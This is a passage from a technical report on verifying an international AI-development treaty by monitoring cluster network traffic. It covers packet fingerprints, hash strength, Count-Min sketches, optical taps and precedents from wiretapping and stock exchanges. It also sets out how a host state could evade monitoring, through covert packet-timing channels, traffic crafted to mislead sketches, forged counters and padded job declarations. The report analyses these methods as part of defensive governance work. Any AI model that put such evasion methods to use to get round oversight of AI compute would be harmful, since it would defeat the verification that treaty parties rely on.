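Larger blocks are more likely to fail this way. At the loss rate used in *Ordered Chaos*, 5 packets in 100,000 on each link, about 1.3% of 256-packet blocks would include a lost packet, compared with 70% of 24,400-packet blocks. Fingerprinting the data in each packet separately makes these cases easy to resolve, because a retransmitted packet produces the same fingerprint. A Merkle tree has the same advantage if the recorder keeps the lower levels until the host has confirmed the block.

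Fingerprinting packets individually is also necessary on networks that spread each transfer over several paths, as MRC does. AMD's *MetaRoCE* (2026) describes another protocol for AI training that works this way.

Mismatches are hardest to avoid on the compute fabric, where the host would have to recompute the data. A 4,096-byte packet can hold 2,048 two-byte numbers, and every bit of every number has to match. Rounding the numbers first would not solve this, because a value near a rounding boundary could round either way. If one number in 1,000 rounded differently, 87% of these packets would fail to match.

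For a model answering users, the host could log the details needed for exact recomputation. According to Cankaya, only one of them, the number of requests processed together, changes while the model is running. For training traffic, a verifier should probably keep the sampled data itself and allow small numerical differences. Allowing these differences would make the comparison less strict, but honest work would pass.

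### Choosing a hash function

Ordinary checksums are not secure enough. Amodo demonstrates this with CRC32, a common error-detecting code, by changing a payment of 1,000 to 9,000 and then adjusting a few bytes of padding so that the checksum stays the same.

The fingerprint also has to be long enough. With N possible fingerprints, the expected number before two match by chance is:

√(πN / 2)

With 64-bit fingerprints, the first collision is expected after about 5.4 billion fingerprints, which a full 400 Gb/s stream would reach in seven and a half minutes. With 128-bit fingerprints, it would take about 61,000 years. Amodo sets 128 bits as the minimum.

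A dishonest host, however, could deliberately search for two blocks with the same fingerprint, send one and store the other. With 128-bit fingerprints, this would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. As a worst case, Cankaya and colleagues assume 200 trillion attempts per second, the rate Bitcoin-mining chips achieve, which would complete the search in 32 hours. They expect a chip designed for longer inputs to be 10 to 100 times slower, but it would still finish in two weeks to four and a half months. Fingerprints of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, would make the search infeasible.

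A secret key could also prevent this search, because the host could not compute fingerprints without it. The fastest algorithms in Amodo's tests, SipHash and AES-GMAC, both use a key. But if only the verifier has the key, the host can't check that the recorder is sending out genuine fingerprints instead of stolen data. If the verifier reveals the key later, the host can check this but can also construct a false block that matches an old AES-GMAC fingerprint. If both sides check the recorder, a 256-bit function that is secure without a secret key, such as SHA-3, is a better choice.

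Cankaya estimates that an FPGA can run SHA-3 at about 34 Gb/s per core, or copy of the hashing circuit. Sideris, Sanida and Dasygenis (2024) reached 36.4 Gb/s on the same family of chips in *Hardware acceleration design of the SHA-3 for high throughput and low area*. Twelve cores could handle about 410 Gb/s and would use roughly 13% of the logic on a $4,000 FPGA. Reading the packet headers would use another 5% to 10%.

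SHA-3 processes data in order, in steps of 136 bytes, so the cores can't share one long block. Each core can instead hash a different packet, and a Merkle tree can then combine the hashes. A full-size packet takes 31 steps and the tree adds about one more, so a recorder would need a thirteenth core. A 64-byte packet takes a whole step, so fingerprinting 595 million of them per second would require 20 cores, only about a fifth of the chip.

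These figures suggest that an FPGA could handle the small packets that overwhelmed Amodo's 32-core server. It could also avoid the bottleneck in Amodo's DPU test, in which every packet crossed the card's memory twice. But the calculation relies on the speed of a single core, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does this. A working 400 Gb/s prototype would be much better evidence.

### Guessing the data from its fingerprint

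Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but a verifier could guess the data and compare fingerprints. A language model might choose each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If every packet contained one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier could compute all 200,000 fingerprints and use them to identify the token in each packet. An unpredictable detail in the message, such as an exact time, would make this harder.

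Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip running at the Bitcoin-mining rate could guess plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or having each fingerprint cover more packets. Covering 100 packets per fingerprint would make guessing impractical.

Larger blocks do not stop the verifier from recognizing data it already has. If a server read a public dataset over the storage fabric, the verifier could fingerprint its own copy and might recognize the traffic. To prevent this, the host could give the recorder a secret value to add to each block before hashing. The host could still check every fingerprint, but the verifier could not test its guesses without that value. With 256-bit SHA-3, knowing the value would not help the host forge a block.

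### Keys for encrypted links

On an encrypted link, the recorder fingerprints the encrypted data, so the host has to keep the encryption keys as well as the originals to reproduce the fingerprint. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host store each session's key with its data and give it to the secure checking facility after the session ends. Since a host could hide messages in keys it chose freely, they suggest that both sides generate the keys together. The host should also give the verifier a fingerprint of each key when the session begins, so it can't later substitute one that decrypts the traffic to something innocent. If protected hardware never released the keys, the parties would probably have to turn off encryption on the tapped links. According to Cankaya's research note, this mainly concerns NVIDIA's chips, because those from Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links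 between accelerators.

### The Count-Min sketch

Sometimes a verifier only needs to know how much data each pair of machines exchanged. *Distributed Recoverable Sketches (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that a switch often can't keep an exact count for every flow (packets with the same addresses and ports), because packets arrive too quickly and fast memory is scarce. A sketch needs fewer counters because flows share them.

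*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min sketch, one of the most widely used designs. It is a grid of counters with d rows and w columns, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every flow to one counter in that row. When a packet arrives, the device adds the packet's size to its flow's counter in each row. To estimate a flow's total, the device looks up that flow's counters and takes the smallest value.

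Other flows may share a counter, so each one can be too high but never too low. The smallest has the least extra traffic in it. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the grid needs:

w = e / ε columns and d = ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up

where e is about 2.718. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then too high by no more than ε times all the traffic counted. The reasoning is short. Any other flow has a 1/w chance of sharing a given counter, so the average excess in a counter is at most ε/e of all traffic. The chance that the excess is more than e times that average is less than 1/e. For the estimate to be wrong, this has to happen in every row, which has a probability below e^(−d), and that is at most δ.

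For an error of 0.00001 and a failure probability of 0.001:

w = 271,829 and d = 7

271,829 × 7 counters × 8 bytes ≈ 15 MB

On a full 400 Gb/s stream, an error of 0.00001 of the total traffic is 43 GB over a day but only 1.8 GB over an hour. One exchange of updates for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB, so it could be lost within the error of a daily sketch but would be clearly visible in an hourly one. Saving a new sketch every hour would take about 365 MB of storage a day.

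An exact table can be a better choice than a sketch when it is small. The one described earlier, for a leaf switch with 32 network cards, takes only 1.2 MB. Sketches are more useful when there are too many flows to list in advance, as at the edge of a site. If the recorders on several links use the same hash functions, the verifier can also add their sketches counter by counter to estimate totals for all the links, but it must avoid double-counting packets that pass two recorders.

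### Sketches at line rate

A Count-Min sketch does not store the names of flows, so the verifier has to know which ones to look up. *A streaming algorithm and hardware accelerator for top-K flow detection* (Gallardo-Pavesi, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes an FPGA design that also lists the largest flows. It uses a related sketch with many small counters for small flows and fewer large counters for big ones. A second hash function assigns each flow to one of thousands of short lists, and each list keeps only its largest entries.

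The design processes one packet per clock cycle at 392 MHz, enough for a 200 Gb/s link even if all the packets are small. That is also 33 times the rate at which full-size packets arrive on a 400 Gb/s stream. In tests on recorded internet traffic, it listed up to 32,768 of the largest flows. More than 94% of the listed flows were among the largest, and its packet counts were off by less than 2% on average.

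The design would need some changes for AI traffic. The tests covered one minute of traffic at a time, and the largest counters have 32 bits. A single RDMA flow at 400 Gb/s would overflow a 32-bit counter in about six minutes. The design also counts packets, whereas a verifier would usually want bytes.

### Traffic chosen to mislead a sketch

The error bound assumes that the traffic does not depend on the hash functions, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for a host that wants to cheat. If the host knew the functions, it could choose addresses and port numbers to make particular flows share counters. It could not make a Count-Min estimate too low, but it could inflate the estimates for legitimate flows and then dismiss a real transfer as another error.

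Lists of the largest flows are easier to attack. If each list has room for six flows, a host could choose port numbers that assign an undeclared transfer to the same list as six larger declared ones, so that it never appears. Gallardo-Pavesi and colleagues use MurmurHash3, a fast hash function that is not cryptographically secure, so their design would need a different function for treaty verification.

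The remedy is a keyed hash such as SipHash, with a secret key that the verifier's device picks at random and replaces every hour. Without the key, the host can't predict which flows will collide. The host also must not see the sketch before the hour ends, because it could learn from the counts. Afterward, the verifier can safely reveal the key, since the host can no longer change the traffic. The host can then recompute the sketch from its own records and confirm that the device sent nothing else. Designing the hardware should be manageable, since Zambreno and a colleague at Iowa State University already have an FPGA design for SipHash.

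### What each record can prove

The volumes in this table are for one direction of a full 400 Gb/s link.

| Record | Volume per day | What it can prove later | What it reveals to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% sample | 430 GB | The exact data in the sample | Pieces of models and users' data, unless a secure facility holds them |
| 64-byte headers | 66 TB | Which machines communicated, when and how much | The full communication pattern |
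| Fingerprint per packet | 33 TB | Whether the host has produced the original data | Timing and volume, and any data the verifier can guess |
| Fingerprint per megabyte | 130 GB | The same, if the host can reproduce the whole block | The same, but guessing is harder |
| Hourly sketches | 365 MB | Approximate totals for flows the verifier can name | Those totals |

A verifier could combine sketches with samples on the compute fabric. For example, if hourly sketches showed that two units had exchanged 10 TB but the declared job accounted for only 8 TB, the verifier could check more of the stored samples from the links between those units. It should still check some samples at random, because an undeclared job could replace declared traffic without changing the total.

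## Precedents in lawful interception and stock exchange monitoring

Phone companies, intelligence agencies and stock exchanges have long tapped busy networks, which is good evidence that taps are practical. It is weaker evidence that a treaty verifier could trust the taps, because in these systems the monitor owns the site or has the owner's help, whereas a treaty verifier would be monitoring the owner. Cankaya is more optimistic, arguing that in financial regulation, taps already work between parties that distrust each other.

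### Who controls a lawful wiretap

In lawful interception, a phone or internet company gives the authorities a customer's communications under a warrant. The architecture for mobile networks from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was updated in July 2026 and uses three separate interfaces. The carrier receives the warrant over HI1, then sends the agency metadata, such as the target's identity and the time of an event, over HI2 and the content of the communications over HI3. A warrant can cover metadata, content or both.

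The US standard J-STD-025-A divides the work in much the same way, and 3GPP, the international group that develops mobile phone standards, has published a table matching the two sets of terms.

| Task | ETSI term | US term | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize the interception | HI1 | Law enforcement administration | Agency or court |
| Set it up | Administration function | Service provider administration | Carrier |
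| Find and copy the traffic | Point of interception | Access function | Carrier |
| Send metadata | HI2 | Call data channel | Carrier |
| Send content | HI3 | Call content channel | Carrier |
| Store and analyze | Monitoring facility | Collection function | Agency |

US law also leaves the copying to the carrier. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* (1994), part of a law known as CALEA, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to a location away from its premises. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* (1994) requires both legal authorization and the intervention of a carrier employee to activate an interception inside the carrier's switching premises.

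These rules protect other customers, but the agency has to trust the carrier. A 2002 draft of J-STD-025-A, circulated by 3GPP, requires timestamps to be accurate only to within 200 milliseconds, and a 400 Gb/s link can carry 10 GB in that time. The draft does not require carriers to synchronize their clocks, protect messages from alteration or authenticate the sender.

ETSI's newer, stricter architecture gives interception functions their own security domain and requires the carrier to configure and test them before the associated network equipment handles live traffic. An optional interface, HI4, can notify the agency when someone starts, changes or stops an interception. But the notices come from the carrier's delivery system, so a dishonest carrier might be able to falsify them.

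A carrier usually has little reason to protect a suspect, but in a treaty the host would be both the carrier and the suspect. Copying CALEA's activation rule would also defeat random sampling, because the host's employees would know which link the verifier was about to record.

Existing US law would probably not give a verifier access. CALEA exempts equipment that supports private networks, which seems to include an AI cluster's compute fabric. It also does not let agencies dictate equipment design, and it does not require carriers to decrypt traffic that customers encrypted themselves. A treaty would need its own rules on access, approved devices and encryption keys.

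### Splitters on internet backbones

The best-documented use of optical splitters for surveillance was at AT&T's building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, made it public in 2006. In an account published by the documentary program Frontline, he describes cables running from a splitter cabinet on the seventh floor to a "secret room" on the sixth. The room's equipment list included routers and a Narus STA 6400, a traffic analysis system. *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*, a summary by EFF, a digital rights group that sued over the surveillance, describes the room as controlled by the National Security Agency (NSA).

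Reid (2018), an expert for the plaintiffs in the later case *Jewel v. NSA*, analyzed the evidence in *Declaration of Dr. Brian Reid*. He concluded that the splitters copied everything on the tapped peering links, which connect AT&T to other companies' networks. Like any passive splitter, they could not examine a message before copying it. Searching the traffic with routers or switches in its path would have required hundreds or even thousands of devices and slowed all of it.

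To search an email for a "selector", such as a particular address, the NSA first had to capture the packets and reassemble most of the message. Selection therefore reduced the amount of data the agency kept without reducing the amount the splitters copied. In October 2011, the court that oversees this surveillance found that the NSA had acquired about 13.25 million internet transactions from backbone collection in the first half of that year. That averages less than one per second across the whole program, whereas a full 400 Gb/s link carries about 12 million large packets per second in each direction.

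A treaty verifier could not reduce traffic so easily. The NSA knew which addresses to look for, but a host would not label the packets of an undeclared job.

Reid based his conclusions on AT&T documents and witnesses' observations, not an inspection of the room. The files in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*, about the first major lawsuit over the program, include classified declarations from the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. The judge refused to dismiss that case in July 2006, but Congress gave the carriers retroactive immunity two years later. Neither lawsuit reached trial, so no court tested Reid's account against the equipment.

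Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, collects traffic at DE-CIX in Frankfurt, one of the world's largest internet exchange points. The exchange's operator challenged the orders to provide copies of traffic, but the Federal Administrative Court dismissed its case in May 2018. The ruling shows that a state can compel a company on its own territory to accept taps, but not that one state can impose them on another.

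German law at the time limited this kind of collection to 20% of the lines' capacity. Lines usually run well below capacity, so the limit could allow the BND to copy much more than 20% of the traffic. A treaty that caps sampling should therefore define the cap as a share of actual traffic.

The BND then searched its copies for chosen terms. A parliamentary oversight panel reported that about 37 million messages matched in 2010, partly because of spam, and only 213 provided useful intelligence. Those figures cover all of the BND's strategic surveillance, not only DE-CIX. An intelligence service can discard 170,000 false matches for every useful one, but a treaty verifier might have to ask the host to explain each false match.

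### Intruders in interception systems

In 2004 and 2005, intruders used interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to listen to calls on more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing wiretaps, but its switches already contained the functions that copy calls. The intruders installed software that activated those functions and hid the changes from Vodafone's staff. Engineers found the software only after it had run for months and disrupted some text messages.

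In 2024, news reports revealed that a group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several US carriers. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed the intrusions to hackers affiliated with China. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. In August 2025, the United States and allied governments linked the hackers to three Chinese companies, but China denies involvement.

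The official statements do not establish that the hackers got in through interception systems. But information about court-ordered surveillance could help a foreign intelligence service learn whom American investigators were watching.

The Greek case shows that copying functions built into equipment can be a risk even if nobody plans to use them. Port mirroring already gives an intruder such a function, and a monitoring output on a scale-up switch chip would add another. An optical splitter avoids this problem, but the recorder behind it could still be a target, especially if it stored samples of model weights or a schedule of the links it would record next.

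### Timestamping trades at stock exchanges

Trading firms put their servers in an exchange's data center, an arrangement called co-location, because a few microseconds can determine whose order comes first. The exchange needs an accurate record of when each order arrived. According to Cankaya, Deutsche Börse, which runs Germany's main stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to capture all co-location traffic. The devices come from Metamako, now part of the network company Arista.

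Deutsche Börse also sells trading firms files of high-precision timestamps, which the firms can compare with their own records. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose is similar in that each side records for itself when a fingerprint arrives.

Regulators also set rules for clocks. Those under MiFID II, a European Union law on financial markets, took effect in January 2018. They limited how far a clock could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and set the smallest unit that timestamps had to record:

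| Activity | Maximum difference from UTC | Timestamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that processes orders within 1 ms | 100 µs | 1 µs or finer |
| Slower exchange | 1 ms | 1 ms or finer |
| High-frequency trading firm | 100 µs | 1 µs or finer |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 ms | 1 ms or finer |
| Trading by voice | 1 s | 1 s or finer |

Even the strictest limit would be too loose for some treaty uses. Two clocks that each differed from UTC by 100 microseconds could disagree by 200 microseconds, enough time for light to travel 40 kilometers through fiber. A verifier could match bursts lasting several milliseconds with a declared job, but could not detect a detour through a nearby building. Vendors claim their capture equipment is about 10,000 times as accurate, so the obstacle is the legal standard rather than the available technology.

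The rules also required firms to identify the exact point where their systems applied a timestamp and to show that this point stayed the same. A treaty should require this too, because a timestamp applied after a queue can be milliseconds late.

### How well the comparison holds

| | Backbone splitters | Stock exchange | Treaty taps in the compute fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | Typically 2.5–10 Gb/s in the early 2000s | Often 10 Gb/s | 400–800 Gb/s |
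| Site owner | Carrier that cooperates or must obey the law | Exchange doing the monitoring | Host under scrutiny |
| Monitored party | Users of the network | Trading firms | State, or a company it may protect |
| May the monitor read the content? | Yes, within legal limits | Yes | Only in a secure facility, if at all |

Cankaya gives a range of 10 to 400 Gb/s for monitoring systems of this kind, but among the examples only NEOX's taps reach 400 Gb/s on a single link. Cankaya does not name an exchange that uses them at that speed. The LDA NeoTap X, a financial compliance device, captures 100 Gb/s.

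Financial monitoring equipment matches link speeds much better at the edge of a site than inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100 Gb/s as typical for a data center's outside links, a speed that existing financial equipment can handle. Exchanges also capture all the traffic on their monitored links, as a verifier would want to do at the edge.

The analogy is weakest on ownership. A trading firm that wants to mislead a regulator can't rewire the exchange's building or replace the recorder there, and it can lose access to the market if it refuses monitoring. A cluster's host controls the building and could expel the inspectors, so a treaty would need its own penalties for obstruction.

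Equipment that withstands attacks by a trading firm might not withstand those of a state that has more resources and can tamper with chips before delivery. The closest precedent Cankaya gives for that threat is the Infodas SDoT, an FPGA-based network card for classified German networks. Its makers load the final circuit design in a secure facility after another company has manufactured the chip, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to plant a useful backdoor. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET, but those users all trust the German approval process. China or Russia would have little reason to trust it, so the card is a precedent for protecting one side's equipment, not for building a device that rivals both trust.

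The rules on reading content differ just as much. Exchanges have to read orders to carry them out, and police can read what a warrant covers. No one using these systems has to prove a violation from fingerprints while the monitored party keeps the original data, so a treaty pilot would have to test that from the beginning.

Treaty verification could still use lawful interception's separation of metadata from content. A treaty could let the verifier receive traffic volumes and fingerprints routinely, but require a formal challenge before a secure facility examined any content. Unlike the target of a wiretap, the host could know that a challenge had taken place, as long as it did not know in advance which traffic the verifier would choose.

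## What a host state could bypass or forge at each capture point

Views on where to capture traffic differ mainly over how far a verifier can rely on equipment that the host controls. Counters are cheap and cover nearly every port, but the host's own machines report them. A splitter is much harder to falsify, but the host may be able to send traffic around it. Any capture scheme can fail in four ways:

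- bypass, where traffic never passes the capture point;
- false readings, where the equipment misreports the traffic that passed;
- lost or altered records, where someone deletes or changes a correct reading afterward;
- misleading traffic, where the records are genuine but the accelerators did different work from what the host declared.

Cankaya's working paper assumes a "covert adversary", meaning a host that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. The longer an undeclared job runs, the more likely the verifier is to detect it. If the chance of detection were 1% each day, and each day's chance were independent, a three-month job would have a 60% chance of being detected. The daily chances might not be independent, because a host could secretly build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it. A method that always works on the copy might work every day on the real system. The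 verifier therefore needs several kinds of checks, so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

### Trust and control at each capture point

| Capture point | Controlled by | Verifier must trust | Coverage | Content seen | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network card counters | Host | Card firmware and reporting software | Listed cards, not NVLink | Totals | False readings, bypass |
| Switch counters | Host | Switch firmware and settings | Ports on listed switches | Totals | False readings, bypass |
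| Port mirroring | Host | Switch settings and filters | Selected Ethernet ports, including copper | Whole or shortened packets | Missing copies |
| In-band telemetry | Host | Every switch on the path | Traffic the host chooses to monitor | Route and timing | False readings, omitted traffic |
| Optical taps | Verifier, inside the host's building | Splitters, its own recorders and the cabling plan | Tapped fibers, usually sampled | Everything on the fiber | Bypass |
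| Packet brokers | Verifier, if placed behind taps | Broker software | Whatever the taps deliver | Depends on the filters | Lost or altered records |
| Edge gateway | Both sides | Its own processors and the site's boundary | Known exits, no internal traffic | Prompts, answers, files and commands | Bypass, hidden messages |
| Vendor-modified chips | Vendor, then host | Chip design and manufacture | Traffic through the chip, including copper | Samples of data | False readings |

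The table leaves out misleading traffic because it affects every capture point.

### Records from the host's own equipment

A verifier who relies on network card counters also has to trust the host's list of cards. The program that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested monitored only each server's main Ethernet card and internal bus. A complete version would cover every card and the management networks. Attestation by a security chip would make the readings harder to falsify, but these chips have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's trusted platform module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification.

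Switch counters provide a simple check, since the bytes a card sends should match the bytes that arrive at the switch port on the other end of the cable. A mismatch would expose a faulty counter or a careless forgery, but a host state could prevent a mismatch by changing both readings. It could also forge mirrored packets and in-band telemetry to match. If all these records agree, that is good evidence against an accident but weak evidence against deliberate forgery, because the same administrators run all the devices.

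Optical taps can supply a record that the host did not produce. If the host falsified records for 1% of its links, recording 300 randomly chosen links would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the affected links. The choice has to be secret, but the host can see where technicians have installed splitters. The verifier could put splitters on every link and secretly choose which links to record, as Cankaya proposes for traffic between units. Moving a few splitters between links without notice would require fewer splitters, but each move would interrupt a link.

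### Taps and brokers

The main danger with optical taps is that the host could send traffic over a path without one. A host might also interfere with the fiber between a splitter and its recorder. Monitoring the optical power would help reveal this, because the split ratio is fixed and the power on the monitor branch should follow the laser's output. A sudden, lasting change suggests that someone has disconnected, bent or spliced the fiber. For example, inserting a second 90/10 splitter between the laser and the tap would lower the reading by about 0.8 dB.

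A dirty connector or a replacement module can cause a similar change. The verifier could compare each change with the host's repair log and inspect the link if the log doesn't explain the change. Power monitoring can't reveal an extra cable that has no tap.

A packet broker behind the taps belongs to the verifier, so the host would have to compromise it to make it drop or alter packets. If the recorder numbers and fingerprints packets before they reach the broker, a gap in the numbers shows that packets are missing, and an altered packet no longer matches its fingerprint.

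### Hidden exits from the site

An edge gateway can control only the traffic that passes through it, and even then some hidden messages may get through. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a 100 Gb/s link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each of the gateway's 10-millisecond windows. By varying the number of packets, a host could send about 19 bits per window:

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits

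19 bits × 100 windows per second = 1.9 kb/s

That is enough for roughly 60 to 120 tokens per second. Varying the order of packets from different connections could convey much more. The proposed remedy is to give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and always send the connections in the same order.

Information could also leave without using a cable. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats closing these routes as essential to any scheme based on taps. Cankaya's research note reports that radio emissions from computer memory have carried about 1,000 bits per second over three meters in a laboratory, and about 100 over seven meters. Cankaya guesses that tightly restricted edge traffic could also leak about 100 bits per second.

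Cankaya considers accidental emissions from memory a negligible risk if the site uses basic defenses such as radio jamming. The working paper gives priority to radio and power lines, and recommends filters for the power lines. A purpose-built transmitter could send data much faster than accidental emissions, so inspectors would also have to search for hidden radios.

### Whether inspectors can trust a modified chip

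A monitoring output on a switch chip or retimer could cover copper links, but the verifier would have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes an attack in which a manufacturer changes the distribution of dopants, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it.

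Baker and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest removing the layers of randomly chosen chips one at a time, scanning each layer and comparing it with the published design. They cite research suggesting that careful scanning could find even some attacks that do not change the digital circuit. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors cannot use it on chips that stay in service. A verifier would still have to test those chips with known programs and compare their samples with other evidence.

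### Genuine traffic, false declaration

A host could make a false declaration even if the traffic records were perfect. Baker and colleagues describe several ways for it to exaggerate how much computing a declared job took, which would leave accelerators free for undeclared work. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code padded with calculations that the accelerators never performed. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and demand intermediate results from random steps, but padded code appears harder to detect.

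A host could also join records from different training runs and present them as one run. Nearly every segment would pass if the verifier recomputed it, because only the joins are false. If a record had 10,000 segments and one false join, checking 100 random segments would have a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, and fully recomputing a few.

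Other tests check that the training data were in a verifiably random order and that each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the data it processed most recently. Researchers have tried these methods only in limited experiments. Taps inside the cluster would make a false declaration harder to construct, because the recomputed values would also have to match data the recorders captured at the time.

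The verifier could also limit the memory available to undeclared models. Baker and colleagues suggest filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and checking that the cluster can return it. Cankaya estimates in a working paper that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives. The pod couldn't do much else in the meantime, so this check suits occasional inspections.

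### Inspections, seals and cameras

Physical inspection is the main defense against bypass. Besides checking the cabling plan, inspectors could count the chips and record their unique identifiers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. Seals on ports and cabinets would show whether anyone had opened them since the last visit, and cameras could show who did. Because a host might counterfeit a seal, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of sealed enclosures.

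Cankaya's overview assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. It does not rely solely on seals, signing keys or "unclonable functions", which identify a chip by tiny manufacturing variations, to defend against tampering.

Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of permanent presence. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked shipments from an American plant in Utah. But inspectors at the gate would not be enough for a data center, because fiber is much easier to hide than a missile and technicians regularly bring in new cables.

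### Comparing independent records

If taps near both ends of a path record the same packet, their fingerprints of it should match. A packet that appears at only one end may have taken another route, or a switch may have dropped it. Random sampling makes this comparison difficult, because two recorders that each independently kept one packet in 10,000 would both keep only about one in 100 million. The recorders could select the same packets by using the same secret keyed hash. With Cankaya's optical switches, the verifier would also have to record both ends of the path at the same time.

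Power meters could provide evidence where no tap can reach, including inside copper racks. A verifier could estimate how much power the declared chips and jobs should use and compare that with actual use. Baker and colleagues point out that this is difficult to estimate because the share of a chip's computing capacity in use can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job. They suggest looking for excess power use, power patterns that do not fit the declared job, and declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow.

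In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, a hidden job on 256 that the host had declared idle would add at most about 1.6% of the GPUs' combined maximum power draw. A power meter for the whole site could easily miss this increase, but a meter on each unit would show a supposedly idle unit drawing a lot of power. Power use is weaker evidence when the host has declared the same GPUs busy with another job.

### Signatures that last for years

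Each recorder can sign its records with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can forge them. It can also include a hash of the previous record in each new one, which makes later deletions and changes detectable. A signature proves which key signed a record, but it doesn't prove that the reading was correct. If someone steals a key, the parties need a way to revoke it.

Signatures must also stay secure for as long as the parties might dispute the records. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most systems use today, and other weaknesses may emerge sooner. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They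 named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which aim to resist quantum attacks.

A treaty system should therefore use post-quantum signatures from the start. Signatures under ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, take about 2.4 to 4.6 kB each, far more than a 32-byte fingerprint. A recorder could sign the root of a Merkle tree once a second, which would produce at most about 400 MB of signatures a day.

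The parties should also plan for another change of algorithm. A recorder that nobody can reprogram remotely is safer from attack, but inspectors would have to visit every device to update it. They could protect old records by signing them again before the original algorithm became insecure. Each side should keep its own copy of every fingerprint, so a later forgery would conflict with the other side's copy.

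### The host's risk of theft

The host has to let its rival's equipment into some of its most valuable facilities. A recorder could contain a hidden function that sends out pieces of model weights, or someone could swap an approved recorder for an altered one during delivery. Baker and colleagues propose using a shared open design, having the host oversee manufacturing and scan the devices, and having engineers take apart a random sample. Cankaya would also keep the devices under surveillance from the factory to the cluster.

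Random inspection protects the host less well than the verifier, because the verifier is looking for a large violation that leaves many traces, while a single altered recorder might be enough to steal a secret from the host. If a site had 780 recorders, one for each unit, taking apart 78 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered recorder if ten had been altered, but only a 10% chance if just one had been.

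It is therefore more important for the host to check every device's output than to take a few devices apart, and splitters let it do so. The devices could send the fingerprints in batches at fixed intervals, in the same order as the original traffic, so that their timing and order can't carry a message.

Inspectors could also be spies. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host representatives stay with inspectors throughout a visit. The working paper suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Cameras need similar limits, since footage of server rooms could reveal equipment and routines unrelated to the agreement.

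### Sabotage through active devices

A passive splitter cannot change the host's traffic, but an active gateway, a bandwidth limiter or a modified network card could. The host's worst fear might be that the verifier would shut down many clusters at once during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, so that the verifier can't easily send a command to all of them, and requiring approval from several parties before anyone uses a device to enforce the rules.

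The parties would still need to decide what happens when a gateway fails. If the failure cuts the link, the verifier could cause expensive outages and blame faulty equipment. If the link stays open without monitoring, the host has an incentive to cause failures. Spare gateways would make either outcome less likely. The parties could also install a sealed emergency connection that only the host could open. They would agree that opening it would trigger an immediate inspection and that the cluster would stop work until the inspection ended. This would let the host regain access to its equipment without letting the cluster run unmonitored.

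Even a device that only records traffic could cause damage if installed poorly. The host should be able to test every link before and after technicians install a splitter, and to remove a faulty splitter quickly with inspectors present.

### False alarms and accusations

A mismatched fingerprint might mean that the host cheated, but a flipped bit, a packet dropped by a switch or a bug in the verifier's software could also cause one. Cankaya points out in a working paper that it is dangerous either to excuse every mismatch or to treat every one as a violation. A host that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier makes no allowance for errors.

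Equipment fails often enough that a host could pass off deliberate failures as accidental ones. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. That is about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs. The verifier could not prove that any single failure was deliberate, but it could look for a pattern. If failures are independent, the daily total typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a 5% increase, or about 5 extra failures a day, would not stand out. Over 30 days, the same increase would add 144 failures, while chance variation would typically be about 54. Real failures can occur in bursts, so the host and verifier should measure normal variation before agreeing on a limit.

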